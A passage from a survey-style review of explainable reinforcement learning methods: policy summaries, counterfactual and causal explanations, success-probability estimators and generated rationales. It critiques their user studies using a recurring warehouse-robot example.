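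The bars also replaced the video, so it is unclear how well the two would work together. It is less certain than Septon and colleagues suggest that the bars are faithful to the agents' behaviour. The agents learned with HRA, and Juozapaitis and colleagues found that this algorithm's separate estimates do not describe the same future behaviour. The agent adds up these estimates to choose an action, but a tall bar may represent a reward that the agent will not go on to collect.

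### Showing where two agents differ

Separate summaries are a poor way to compare two competent agents, because both may assign high importance to the same moments and act alike in them. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) introduces DISAGREEMENTS, an algorithm that searches for moments when two agents would act differently.

1. Let one agent play, and at every step check what the other would do.

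2. When they differ, let the other agent continue on its own from that state for a few steps, and record where it ends up.

3. Return to the state where they parted and continue with the original agent.

4. Repeat with the roles reversed, then rank the disagreements by how much the two end states differ in value:

   importance = |V(end state of one agent) − V(end state of the other)|

V is the sum of both agents' estimates, after rescaling to make them comparable. If two cars overtake a lorry on different sides and end up in the same place, the disagreement scores 0. The final video shows both agents together.

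In a study with 74 people, participants compared three agents that played Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. Those who saw DISAGREEMENTS summaries were significantly better at identifying the stronger agent in all three pairs. In another study, 45 people judged which of two driving agents gave more weight to a given factor, such as speed or distance from other cars. Participants did significantly better with DISAGREEMENTS than with HIGHLIGHTS for one pair of agents but not for the other.

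A video of disagreements doesn't show how common they are, so two agents that differ once an hour could look as different as two that differ every second. Saulières lists only two works on comparing policies. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) studies a related problem, in which people give an agent feedback and then judge from demonstrations how its policy has changed.

### Real behaviour and wrong impressions

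Clips have an advantage over surrogate trees because they show what the agent actually did, but a few clips can still give a false impression. In the Frogger study, people who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries often failed to recognise the best agent, and some called it "indecisive". Amitai and Amir trace this to a single clip in which the frog jumped back and forth between logs. In the driving study, every HIGHLIGHTS clip of one agent happened to show it in the bottom lane, although it was rewarded for keeping its distance from other cars. Similarly, DISAGREEMENTS summaries made an agent look careless about distance because its lane was empty in the clips.

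Amir and Amir suggest telling viewers how likely each situation is, so that they don't give too much weight to one event. This would have helped with the frog, but viewers still wouldn't know why an agent acted as it did. In Lage and colleagues' grid task, some participants concluded that the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, even though they knew from the instructions that it responded only to the colour of the tiles. Clips of the warehouse robot would likewise suggest that it avoids people, and nothing in them would point to the yellow vests. Some researchers now have a language model write an interpretation instead of leaving viewers to work it out from clips.

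### Letting the viewer ask for clips

Viewers who suspect that a clip is unrepresentative could check by asking for more. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025), in *ASQ-IT*, built a system that lets them do this. The user chooses a start, an end and a condition for the time between them from drop-down menus. For example, a user can ask to see a car start in lane 1 behind another car and reach lane 4 while staying behind a car throughout. The system translates this into a formula in temporal logic:

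(lane 1 and behind) and next (behind until lane 4)

The system then searches recorded runs for the end of a matching passage and works backwards to find the start. The menus for the driving simulator allow 30,000 queries. Amitai and colleagues first let people type freely, but requests such as "The Frog can hop away from vehicles" were too ambiguous for the system to use.

Forty people recruited online tested the menus after about ten minutes of training. They answered six multiple-choice questions by matching queries to videos or descriptions. About 90% answered correctly on four of the questions, and accuracy on all six was significantly above the 25% expected from guessing. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring the condition between start and end.

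In a second study, participants with some knowledge of AI looked for faults in an agent. They performed better with ASQ-IT than with a fixed summary, and used ASQ-IT to test their own ideas about the agent's behaviour. Such testing is closer to the experiments that Atrey and colleagues recommend for saliency maps than to watching a highlights video.

The search covers only recorded runs, so finding no clip of a collision doesn't prove that the agent would never cause one. The menus also depend, once again, on named features that an expert has to choose in advance. A manager could ask for clips in which the robot enters an occupied aisle, but could ask about visitors without yellow vests only if the expert had included vests in the menu.

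## Counterfactual and causal explanations

Clips of the warehouse robot show it taking the long aisle, but not what would have happened in the short one, which is often what people want to know. The AI researcher Tim Miller, drawing on the social sciences, argues that someone who asks why an event happened usually means why it happened rather than something else. The event is the "fact" and the alternative is the "foil". *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) quotes the psychologist Denis Hilton making a similar point, that every why-question contains an implicit "rather than".

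"Why did the robot take the long aisle rather than the short one?" could still be any of three questions.

| Question | Answer for the robot | How methods find it |
|---|---|---|
| What would have followed from the other action? | The trip would have been quicker, but with a higher risk of a collision | Simulate the alternative |
| What change in the state would have changed the action? | With nobody in the short aisle, the robot would have taken it | Generate or search for a similar state in which the agent acts differently |
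| How does the action lead to the goal? | The long aisle keeps the robot away from the person, which makes a collision less likely, so it loses fewer points | Follow a causal graph from the action to the reward |

### What would have followed from another action

A simulation can show the answer to the first question as events, rather than as points in reward bars. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) presents a four-step method that lets the user propose a whole course of action, such as "move right until you hit a wall, then move up".

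1. Turn the proposal into a policy by adding a bonus, Q_I, to the agent's own Q-values for the actions the user named:

   Q_f(s, a) = Q(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

At the junction, a bonus of 1.4 is enough to make the robot take the short aisle, because 5.0 + 1.4 is more than 6.3. The bonus shrinks with distance from the current state, so the robot gradually returns to its usual policy.

2. Simulate both policies for a set number of steps, using a model of how actions change the state.

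3. Translate the simulated states into concepts that the user knows, such as "next to a person", with classifiers trained for this purpose.

4. Remove the consequences that the two policies share, and put the rest into a sentence template.

The bonus encourages the proposed actions without forcing them. The simulated robot can still stop for the person if that earns more reward in the long run, so the result shows how this robot would handle the short aisle. The printed formula for the reward behind the bonus seems to have its sign reversed, since it would penalise the user's action whenever it is the worse one.

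Step 4 can also leave out the reason for the choice. One version lists only the consequences unique to the agent's own policy. For the robot, that would be the longer trip caused by the detour. The risk to the person appears only if the explanation also lists the consequences unique to the alternative policy.

Even then, the simulation may omit the risk. van der Waa and colleagues suggest following the most probable path when outcomes are uncertain. If the short aisle carries a one-in-ten chance of a collision, the most probable trip through it is quick and safe, so the detour looks pointless. As an alternative, they mention a model that includes all the probabilities, which would avoid this problem.

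In one study, 82 people compared pairs of example explanations and said which ones helped more. They tended to prefer explanations that covered the agent's strategy over those about a single action, and explanations with more information. The task was so simple that the reason for a single action may have seemed obvious. The study measured only preferences, so it doesn't show whether the explanations helped anyone predict the agent's behavior.

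*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* uses video to show what would have happened if an agent had chosen a different action. Its method, COViz, makes the agent take its second-best action once and then lets the policy continue for seven steps. In a driving simulator, the video shows the real car and a red rectangle that moves away from it along the path the car would have taken. In two studies, with 115 and 49 participants after exclusions, people judged which of two reward types mattered more to an agent. The table shows the share of correct answers.

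| What participants saw | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clips | 0.31 | not tested |
| COViz | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| COViz and reward bars | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The combination was significantly better than either display alone in both studies. The single-display scores are hard to interpret. The paper describes them as better than random, but guessing between two answers would score 0.5, so there may have been a third option. In the second study, 57% of participants ranked the videos first and 53% ranked the combination last, even though it helped them most.

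COViz changes only one action, which the agent can often undo. When the researchers selected moments by the gap in Q-values, the cars quickly returned to their original path, so the two videos looked almost identical. The warehouse robot might likewise move one step into the short aisle, turn around and take the long one. The paper suggests forcing a sequence of actions instead. Kim and colleagues' TalkToAgent also accepts alternatives in free text, such as a request for more conservative behaviour.

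*Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) searches for changes to the agent's actions that would improve the outcome. These changes can help a developer improve the agent, but they don't explain why the agent acted as it did.

People who ask contrastive questions may not always learn most from contrastive answers. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compared full descriptions of a policy with descriptions of how it differed from a policy that participants already knew. The full descriptions generally worked better when they were as short as the contrastive ones or shorter, and no worse when they were longer. A contrastive description can be shorter, but the reader has to remember the other policy to use it.

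### What change in the state would have changed the action

A counterfactual state is as similar as possible to the current state but would lead the agent to choose a different action. Saulières found only five methods that produce such states. The first, by Olson and colleagues, generated altered Atari screens and helped people identify a Space Invaders agent that could not see its own laser cannon.

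Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, treat the problem as image translation, like turning a photo of a horse into one of a zebra. They sort screens from the agent's play by the action it chose, then train two networks together. The generator G takes a screen s and a target action a′ and produces a new screen. The discriminator D tries to distinguish real screens from generated ones and to predict the agent's action. Three terms guide the generator:

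- The adversarial term rewards screens that D cannot tell from real ones.
- The action term, −log D(a′ | G(s, a′)), is small when D predicts that the agent would choose a′ on the new screen.
- The reconstruction term, ‖s − G(G(s, a′), a)‖, translates the new screen back to the original action a and measures what the process has lost. This discourages changes that have nothing to do with the action.

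Huber and colleagues tested the generated screens by feeding them to the agents. Three Pac-Man agents chose the target action 46% to 59% of the time, and two Space Invaders agents did so 53% to 70% of the time. With Olson and colleagues' method, the rate was only 17% to 28%. Even so, a caption such as "here the agent would turn left" would be wrong for about half of the Pac-Man screens unless someone checked them first. One likely reason for these errors is that the generator learns from D's approximation of the agent, not from the agent itself. Another is that the agents normally receive four consecutive frames, which show movement, while the method generates one frame and repeats it four times.

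The user study compared three groups, totaling 81 people after exclusions. Everyone saw five important moments from each of three Pac-Man agents. Two groups also had a slider that gradually changed each screen into a counterfactual one.

| Group | Agents whose key object participants identified (out of 3) | Satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No counterfactuals | 0.80 | 3.77 |
| Olson and colleagues' method | 1.18 | 3.20 |
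| GANterfactual-RL | 1.65 | no higher than without counterfactuals |

Participants who were given GANterfactual-RL explanations showed significantly better understanding than both other groups (p = .001 and p = .038). The explanations didn't help them choose the right agent for scoring points or surviving, which also requires knowing which strategy works in Pac-Man. Some participants complained about visual artefacts. Saulières reproduces a worse case from the older method, in which Pac-Man is missing from a screen meant to show when the agent would go left.

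A state can also look realistic and still be impossible. Gajcin and colleagues tested for this with their bike-sharing agent, using simple rules such as a limit on bikes at each station based on its capacity. The rules were satisfied by 82% of the states from a version of GANterfactual-RL and 100% of those from RACCER, a method that searches the states the agent can reach. RACCER gives priority to states that are few actions away, lie on a path the agent would probably follow, and are reliably reached by those actions. One variant explores future actions and another changes past ones. For the robot, these might give "if it waited for the person to leave, it would take the short aisle" and "if it had set off sooner, it would have arrived before the person".

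RACCER's variants needed between 35 and 191 seconds to search for each explanation, while GANterfactual-RL needed less than a millisecond per explanation after more than half a day of training.

Realism has another drawback, which the robot that responds only to yellow vests illustrates. The smallest change that would send this robot down the short aisle is to remove the vest and leave the person there. A developer who saw that picture would find the fault immediately. But if everyone in the training images wears a vest, the adversarial term discourages images of a person without one, and no action by the robot would make a worker take the vest off. Both methods would therefore tend to produce an empty aisle. The explanation "if nobody had been there, the robot would have gone straight" would be true, but it would hide the danger that the robot ignores people without vests. Huber and colleagues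 use almost the same sentence as an example of how a person would explain a warehouse robot, and other researchers have had experts and non-experts rate sentences of this kind.

### Which causal chain links the action to the goal

A counterfactual state shows what the agent's choice depended on, but not what the agent gains by it. To explain the gain, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) uses an "action influence model", a graph whose arrows show which variables affect which others under each action. The paper uses this model to explain an agent that plays a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II.

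1. A person draws the graph. In the game, building supply depots and barracks allows the agent to have more units, which can destroy enemy units and buildings.

2. While the agent trains, a regression fits an equation to each arrow from stored experience. One equation, for example, predicts the number of depots after the agent builds one.

3. To answer "why?", the program follows the arrows from the action to the reward. It keeps the first and last links of the chain and leaves out the middle.

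4. To answer "why not?", it uses the equations to work out the conditions under which the other action would be best, then reports what differs from the current state.

In their example, a user asks why the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks. The agent has one depot, and the model calculates that barracks would be the better choice if it had three. But the user reads only that the agent is adding depots in order to destroy more units and buildings. The template omits the most useful information, the number of depots at which the decision would change.

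A designer could draw a causal graph for the robot, with one arrow from the choice of aisle to the distance from people and another from that distance to collisions. The answer to "why not the short aisle?" would then be that the robot's goal is to avoid collisions, and the long aisle keeps it further from the person.

Madumal and colleagues tested their explanations on 120 people recruited online and split into four equal groups. Participants watched five short clips and could ask "why" or "why not" about any action. They then predicted the agent's next move in eight new clips. They scored two points for a correct answer, one for "I don't know" and none for a wrong answer.

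| Explanation | Mean score (out of 16) |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Variables that the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The simpler causal explanations were significantly better than no explanation (p = .006) and than the list of variables (p = .034), but the more detailed ones were not. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people without explanations learned very little from the clips. Participants also saw the relevant part of the graph next to each sentence, so the study can't show whether the sentences or the graph helped. The causal explanations did not significantly increase trust.

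The main doubt about this approach is whether it explains the agent at all. Madumal and colleagues describe the model as an approximation of the environment's causal structure. Depots lead to more units whether or not the agent's network represents this, and two agents with very different policies could share one graph. A graph with an arrow from "distance from people" to "collisions" would be correct for the warehouse, but it would lead to the same reassuring explanation for a robot that responds only to vests.

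The causal model was tested by using its equations to predict the agent's actions. With the simplest type of regression, the predictions were right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II, 68.4% in a moon-landing game and 56.9% for a walking robot with continuous actions. The prediction rule assumes that the agent will do whatever has the largest effect, so a high score shows that this assumption fits the agent's play, but not that the network chooses actions by following the model's causal links.

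Another limitation is that someone must draw the graph by hand. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) learns the graph from data and can handle continuous actions, but someone still has to divide the environment into meaningful variables first. Like the hand-drawn graph, the learned one describes the environment, so the main doubt remains.

### Recording the influence of each reward

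In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2025) present a method that lets a user propose an alternative to the agent's action and see which sources of reward make it better or worse. Reward decomposition can also provide this information, but it changes how the agent learns. Their method leaves the agent unchanged and trains a separate network, called an influence predictor, for each source of reward.

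Each predictor learns from the agent's own experience but ignores every reward except the one it tracks. It has no say in what the agent does. It treats penalties as positive numbers, because it measures how strong an influence is and not whether it is good or bad:

U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ × (largest U_c in the next state)

When a user asks why the agent didn't do something else, the method takes these steps:

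1. A simulator runs the agent's policy twice, once from the agent's chosen action and once from the user's.

2. For each source of reward, the method averages the predictor's values over the states on each path.

3. It drops any source with similar averages and assigns each of the others to the path where it is stronger.

4. It inserts the name of the source, which the designer has supplied, into a template.

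For a robot that avoids some stairs, the explanation begins "If I go up, I fear falling down the stairs" and adds that going down feels safer. The warehouse robot's version would be "If the robot takes the short aisle, it will pass through a region influenced by collisions; the long aisle feels safer." The predictors supply only the comparison, and the template adds the words "fear" and "feels".

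The predictors' values also differ from the agent's own estimates, because the formula always takes the largest value in the next state. The collision predictor's value is thus calculated as if the robot will go on to cause a collision as quickly as possible. With a 30-point penalty, γ = 0.9 and a person two steps away, it would be 0.9 × 30 = 27, even for a robot that always brakes in time. The robot's own collision term, −3.0, takes its later behaviour into account. "Influence" in this formula is therefore closer to a measure of how near a danger is than of expected harm.

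Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested how well the predictors match the agent by adding up the positive influences, subtracting the negative ones and choosing the action with the highest result. This matched the agent's action 72% of the time in a simple grid, 83% where the influences were stronger, and 73% in Crafter, a two-dimensional game based on Minecraft. The combined values in Crafter were within about 3% of the agent's own estimates, probably because the researchers used a different training algorithm there that learns from what the agent actually does next.

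In their first user study, 81 participants watched an agent cross a grid with coloured shapes, some of them dangerous. The researchers arranged the first round so that everyone predicted the agent's route wrongly. Participants then saw an explanation and predicted the route in two more rounds.

| Explanation | Both predictions correct |
|---|---|
| Experiential | 85.7% |
| Average Q-values of the two routes | 66.7% |
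| Heatmap of the agent's values | 63.2% |
| None | 55.0% |

Only the difference from no explanation was statistically significant. People also rated the experiential explanations as easier to understand than the heatmaps or Q-values.

The second study, with 96 participants, used 15 predictors in Crafter and replaced the game's pictures with unrelated ones so that participants could not rely on knowledge of Minecraft. The explanations listed what the agent would prioritise after its chosen action and after the alternative. With these explanations, correct predictions rose from 40.6% to 71.9%. They stayed at 28.1% with the agent's value estimates and fell slightly without any explanation. Participants who saw the agent's priorities were also significantly better at ranking the factors that influenced its decisions.

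These are large improvements for people without AI training, but the tasks favoured this method. In the grid, participants had to learn which shapes were dangerous, and the sentence named them. In Crafter, the correct answer was the factor with the strongest influence, and the explanation listed the strongest influences. Alabdulkarim and colleagues point out that many participants combined the explanation with other reasoning, so it didn't simply give them the answers. One participant felt that the descriptions covered what the agent was doing "but not necessarily why". The method did not receive the highest trust ratings in either study.

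### Alternatives the agent never learned to evaluate

Answers to "what if the robot had taken the short aisle?" depend on situations the robot avoids. Alabdulkarim and colleagues note that agents visit less important states less often during training, so both the policy and the influence predictors make more mistakes there. A simulator can force the robot into an occupied aisle, but the robot may then drive badly for lack of training there. A video of the resulting collision would make the detour seem justified, even if a robot trained in such aisles could pass people safely.

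A simulation can also contradict the agent's reason. If 1,000 simulated trips down the short, occupied aisle produce 20 collisions at 30 points each, the expected penalty is 0.6 points per trip, not the 3.0 that the robot predicts. The short aisle is then worth 7.4, more than the long aisle's 6.3, so the detour was a mistake. An explanation based only on the simulation would not show why the robot took the detour, while one based only on the robot's estimates would give the real reason but exaggerate the danger.

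*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) trains agents to predict which future states will follow each action. To compare an agent's two best actions, the method subtracts the expectations for the second-best action from those for the best. The resulting pictures were noticeably fuzzier for an agent with a neural network than for one that stored its values in a table.

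## Explanations in sentences before large language models

Several counterfactual methods end by stating their results in a sentence. Programs have produced explanations in words for about fifty years. According to Dazeley and colleagues, Shortliffe and Buchanan discussed in the mid-1970s how an expert system could trace the rules behind its answer. A neural network has no such rules to trace, so before large language models, researchers mostly produced explanations by filling in templates, restating Q-values in more familiar terms, or training a program on what people said while doing the same task.

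### Filling in a template

Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, developed algorithms that let a robot describe its policy and answer questions from the people who work with it. To answer "When do you take the long aisle?", the program does the following:

1. It finds the states in which the policy takes the long aisle.

2. It describes those states with yes-or-no statements that people have supplied, then reduces the description to a short logical expression that fits these states and no others.

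3. It puts the words for that expression into a template such as "I [action] when [condition]".

Suppose the statements for the warehouse robot are "someone is in the short aisle", "I am carrying a parcel" and "my battery is low". They can be true or false in eight combinations, and the robot takes the long aisle in the four where someone is in the short aisle. The parcel and the battery make no difference, so the explanation leaves them out: "I take the long aisle when someone is in the short aisle."

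This sentence has the same content as the two-leaf tree, but readers don't need to know code to understand it. The procedure uses only the action the policy takes in each state, so it doesn't depend on how the controller works inside. Hayes and Shah applied their system to hand-written conditional logic, to agents that store their values in a table, and to deep reinforcement learning. They present it partly as a way for non-experts to diagnose faults.

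Whether it would expose a fault depends on which statements are on the list. If "someone is in the short aisle" were missing, no combination of the others would separate the two choices, and a developer would at least notice the failure. The yellow vests are a harder case because, if everyone wears one, "there is a yellow vest in the short aisle" is true in the same states as "someone is in the short aisle", and the program could pick either, as with the two heights in Pong.

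Like a deep tree, the sentence also becomes hard to follow when the policy depends on many conditions.

A template can also have technical content. Cruz and colleagues cite one by Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes, which warns a person that an action will lead to failure in a certain state "because of" a difference in reward. They object that the explanation still depends on a technical value.

### Three ways to estimate a chance of success

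Hayes and Shah's sentences point to a feature of the state. In *Explainable robotic systems*, Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020) instead aimed to explain how an action helps the robot reach its goal, as in "this action gives an 85% chance of success, compared with 38% for that one". They described three ways to estimate these probabilities, all of which reappear in their 2022 paper on human-like explanations.

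The memory-based estimator counts. T_t is the number of times the robot has taken action a in state s, and T_s is the number of those times that belonged to a run that reached the goal:

P = T_s / T_t

This is an observed frequency over every run since training began, so early mistakes still lower it after the robot has improved. The robot also has to store all its moves, which is impractical in large tasks.

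The learning-based estimator trains a second set of values alongside the Q-values. It replaces the reward with a flag φ, which is 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise, and it doesn't discount:

new P(s, a) = old P(s, a) + α × [φ + P(s′, a′) − old P(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the robot takes there. If the robot always reaches the goal eventually, P approaches 1 no matter how far away the robot starts. Learning P requires a second table of the same size, or a second network.

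The introspection-based estimator needs only the Q-value. It assumes that the robot will receive a final reward R after n more steps, so that Q ≈ R × γⁿ. The distance to the reward is then n ≈ log_γ(Q / R), and the estimator rescales this distance into a percentage:

P = ½ × log₁₀(Q / R) + 1, kept between 0 and 1

This derivation does not measure how often the robot succeeds. Cruz and colleagues chose the constants ½ and 1 to put the curve in a plausible range and make it resemble the other two estimators. At γ = 0.9, each step away from the reward lowers the estimate by about 2.3 percentage points, so the formula gives a robot that never fails a 77% chance of success from ten steps away. At γ = 0.99 it gives 98%, although γ is a training setting and the robot is equally reliable. The formula can also greatly overestimate the chance of success. An action that reaches the goal half the time,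 and otherwise ends the run with no reward, has a Q-value of 0.5R, which the formula converts to 85%.

### Checking the percentages

The formula reproduces the 2022 paper's 89.7% for a Q-value of 0.621, but not its 95.8% for a Q-value of 0.744. With a final reward of 1, the result should be 93.6%:

½ × log₁₀(0.744) + 1 = ½ × (−0.128) + 1 = 0.936

The use of two estimators does not seem to explain the difference. The 2022 paper draws its percentages from both the memory-based and the introspection-based estimator, but the same pair of numbers appears in the 2020 paper, which attributes it to the introspection-based estimator.

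A difference of two percentage points would hardly have changed anyone's opinion of the sentence, but the discrepancy is larger for a robot arm that sorts objects. Its total reward is 3, so a Q-value of 0.237 should become 44.9%. The paper gives 55.1%, which may be a slip because it equals 100% minus 44.9%.

The 2020 experiments allow a comparison of all three estimators. A simulated robot has to reach a table by crossing several rooms, and it fails if it leaves through an exit. In one version, each move has a 10% chance of going wrong. The introspection-based estimate is multiplied by 0.9 to allow for this, so the designer has to know how unreliable the moves are. In a room next to an exit, Cruz and colleagues obtained these values:

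| Action | Q-value | Memory | Learning | Introspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move right, towards the table | 0.8166 | 86.91% | 93.75% | 85.93% |
| Move left, through the exit | 0.1202 | 4.76% | 14.60% | 22.67% |

The estimators give roughly similar values for the good action but not for the bad one, moving left. Moving left takes the robot out of the exit 90% of the time, so the true chance of success can't be more than 10%. Only the memory-based estimate is within that limit. Cruz and colleagues concede that the deviation is larger here, but conclude that the other two estimators are suitable replacements. They base this on high correlations and small average errors for actions in the starting room, which is an easy comparison because all the actions there end up with similar chances of success.

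Even an accurate frequency can mislead. The two routes to the table are equally good, but after 50 training runs without random errors, the memory-based estimate was 70.46% for going right and 48.09% for going left. In the version with random errors, it was 51.02% for right and 68.99% for left, because the robot had happened to explore the left route first. Cruz and colleagues suggest the robot could say it went right because this had the biggest probability of success. That would be true of its experience so far, but a listener would probably conclude that the route on the right is better. They warn that a coherent explanation from a half-trained robot could create unjustified trust.

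A chance of success also doesn't explain some decisions. Suppose a delivery by the warehouse robot is worth 10 points. The introspection formula turns the long aisle's value of 6.3 into 90% and the short aisle's 5.0 into 85%. A worker would think that deliveries through the short aisle fail more often, but the robot's estimates predict a delivery either way, and it takes the detour to avoid a collision. The learning-based estimator would avoid the false percentages, but if both aisles lead to a delivery, it wouldn't explain why the robot chose the long one. Cruz and colleagues propose splitting the reward and estimating a separate probability for each part, which would restore the information shown in reward bars.

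### Ratings from experts and non-experts

For the 2022 trial, Cruz and colleagues recruited 228 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They excluded those who finished in less than five minutes, leaving 183. Participants saw the situation before and after a robot's action in four settings: an island, a set of rooms, the sorting arm and a real Nao robot on video. Each setting had two actions, so each person rated eight explanations. For each action, participants read a randomly chosen sentence with either a Q-value or a probability of success, and rated its usefulness from 0 to 10.

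Half of the explanations were standalone, such as "I moved to the right because…". The other half were counterfactual and compared the robot's action with one it had not taken. The table compares 84 "non-experts", who rated their expertise in machine learning between 0 and 2, with 22 "experts", who rated it between 8 and 10.

| Group and type of sentence | Q-value | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
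| Non-experts, all | 1.94 | 7.56 |
| Non-experts, standalone | 1.38 | 7.25 |
| Non-experts, counterfactual | 2.50 | 7.88 |
| Experts, all | 7.33 | 8.36 |
| Experts, standalone | 7.41 | 8.58 |
| Experts, counterfactual | 7.26 | 8.15 |

Non-experts preferred probabilities by a very large margin. The significance tests are less helpful because they compare the ratings with 5, the midpoint of the scale, rather than with each other. Still, across all participants, the Q-value sentences scored significantly below 5 for all eight actions and the probability sentences significantly above it, so there is little doubt about the overall difference.

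The evidence that non-experts preferred counterfactual sentences and experts preferred standalone ones is much weaker. No test supports it, and the experts' preference was 0.15 points for Q-values and 0.43 for probabilities, among 22 people. The standalone and counterfactual sentences in each setting also explained different actions, so people may have been reacting to the action rather than the type of sentence. A counterfactual sentence also contains two numbers, which gives the reader some idea of the scale.

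The Q-value sentences were also a weak baseline, since hardly anyone would propose them as explanations for the public. "It has a Q-value of −0.411" doesn't explain what a Q-value is, what range it can take or, in the standalone version, how the other actions compare. Unlike the Q-value sentences, the probability sentences named the goal, such as reaching the table, so some of their advantage may come from those words and not from the percentage. A third version with the goal but no number, such as "I moved right to get to the table", would have helped to separate the two effects.

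Finally, participants rated how useful the sentences were but never had to use them. Cruz and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to test comprehension and trust in later work. People's ratings of an explanation often don't match how well they understand it when tested. In this trial, a wrong percentage, which the arm's 55.1% may be, would probably have been rated as highly as a correct one.

### Learning to talk like a player

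Templates and percentages start from the agent's policy, experience or values, whereas Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, start from people. Their program produces rationales, which are plausible reasons for an action in the words a person might use. They acknowledge that a rationale need not reflect how the agent made its decision. They argue that people don't always have access to the reasons for their own behaviour either, but come up with plausible ones when pressed, and that listeners still accept these as some insight into the speaker's mind.

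The program treats explanation as translation, using an encoder-decoder network, which was then common in machine translation. The encoder compresses a description of the game and the action, and the decoder turns the result into a sentence word by word.

To collect training data, the researchers had 12 people play Frogger while thinking out loud, which gave 225 pairs of actions and reasons. That was too few, and free speech is hard to mark as right or wrong, so they wrote a grammar that generated similar sentences for every situation in the game. They trained the network on most of these sentences and tested it on the rest. On three maps, its sentences matched the right grammar rule 69% to 80% of the time, compared with 17% to 20% for a baseline that always used the most common rule.

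This accuracy measures whether the sentence suits the situation. The network receives the action and the states before and after it, but not the agent's Q-values. Two agents that jump left in the same place for different reasons would therefore get the same rationale.

In the warehouse example, a translator trained on explanations from people who steered the robot by hand would learn to produce sentences like "I took the long way because someone was standing in the short aisle", and would do so even for the robot that responds only to vests. If that robot drove towards a visitor without a vest, the translator would have no human example of such a choice. It might produce the usual explanation for driving straight ahead, that the way was clear.

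In a second experiment, 53 people imagined that they were trapped in a dome and depended on robots to fetch food. They watched three robots make identical moves. One gave rationales, one only announced its moves ("I will move right") and one displayed numbers. People were most satisfied with the rationales, then the announcements, then the numbers, and all the differences were significant. Part of the appeal of the robot that gave rationales was its personality. One participant wrote that it "felt like a friend rather than a robot", while another complained that it talked too much. Ehsan and colleagues planned to find out how inaccurate the rationales could become before people lost confidence in them.

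### Reasons from outside the agent's view

*Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019) replaced the grammar with more speech from people. Sixty people played a version of Frogger that paused for ten seconds after each move to record their reason for making it. The game transcribed what they said, and they could correct the transcript. This produced over 2,000 examples.

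The researchers trained a focused-view version of the translator, which received only a 7-by-7 window around the frog, and a complete-view version, which received the whole board. They had found that the smaller window was enough for a reinforcement learning agent to play well. For the same jump to the left, the focused-view version produced "I move to the left so I can jump onto the next log", while the complete-view version produced a longer sentence about logs further up that would not arrive in time.

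In the first study, 128 people rated sentences for five moves. Both versions scored significantly higher than sentences picked at random from the players' speech, and lower than the best human sentences, which three researchers had selected. The random sentences were easy to beat, since many of them described something that wasn't happening. Ehsan and colleagues say this comparison only establishes that the rationales are not nonsensical.

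In the second study, 65 people compared the two versions directly:

| Question | Preferred focused view | Preferred complete view |
|---|---|---|
| Which gives you more confidence in the agent? | 15 | 48 |
| Which would you want after a mistake? | 17 | 46 |
| Which would you want after an unexpected action? | 18 | 45 |

People mostly preferred the complete view because it seemed to show planning. One participant had more confidence in that agent because "it thinks about future steps". But the moves were the same in both cases, so the apparent difference in foresight came entirely from the translator. If an agent sees only the small window, a complete-view explanation could include logs that had no influence on the agent's choice.

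Another participant wanted the detailed rationales after a mistake to "fix a problem within that reasoning". This would not work, because the reasoning comes from the translator and the players it learned from rather than from the agent. A developer who followed it could spend a long time looking for a fault in how the agent tracks distant logs. Ehsan and colleagues do say that rationales may need more technical explanations alongside them.

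The study also provides little evidence about explaining trained agents, because the five moves came from human players. A translator trained on human reasons should do best when it explains human moves. An agent that had learned an unusual strategy would be a harder test, and such agents are the ones people most need explained.

### Faith in numbers

Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) later repeated the three-robot experiment on a larger scale in *The Who in XAI*, comparing 96 students from a university AI course with 83 people who had no background in AI or programming. The robots again made identical moves, but one gave rationales, one gave announcements and one gave numbers. Participants didn't know that the numbers were the Q-values that determined the moves, or which number belonged to which action. They ranked the robots on confidence, intelligence, understandability, friendliness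 and willingness to give them a second chance.

The rationales again ranked highest overall. The odds of a higher rank were 5.5 times as high for the rationales as for the announcements, and 2.66 times as high for the announcements as for the numbers. But people without an AI background ranked the rationales significantly above the announcements only for friendliness, not for understandability (p = .187). The rankings therefore give no clear evidence that the added reasons helped the intended readers.

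The students considered the robot with numbers more intelligent than the one that announced its moves (p = .011). The other group found the numbers the hardest to understand, but did not rank any robot significantly higher for intelligence. Ehsan and colleagues conclude that both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), which discusses the same experiment, gives a different reason for each group. The students associated numbers with logical, algorithmic thinking even when they could not fully understand them, while some of the others thought the robot was intelligent because they couldn't understand its numbers. The paper warns that someone could therefore display manipulated numbers to gain trust.

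This is consistent with the rating of 1.94 that non-experts gave Q-value sentences in the trial by Cruz and colleagues, because they were rating usefulness. People can find a number useless as an explanation and still take it as evidence that the robot is competent.

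## Language models that describe another agent

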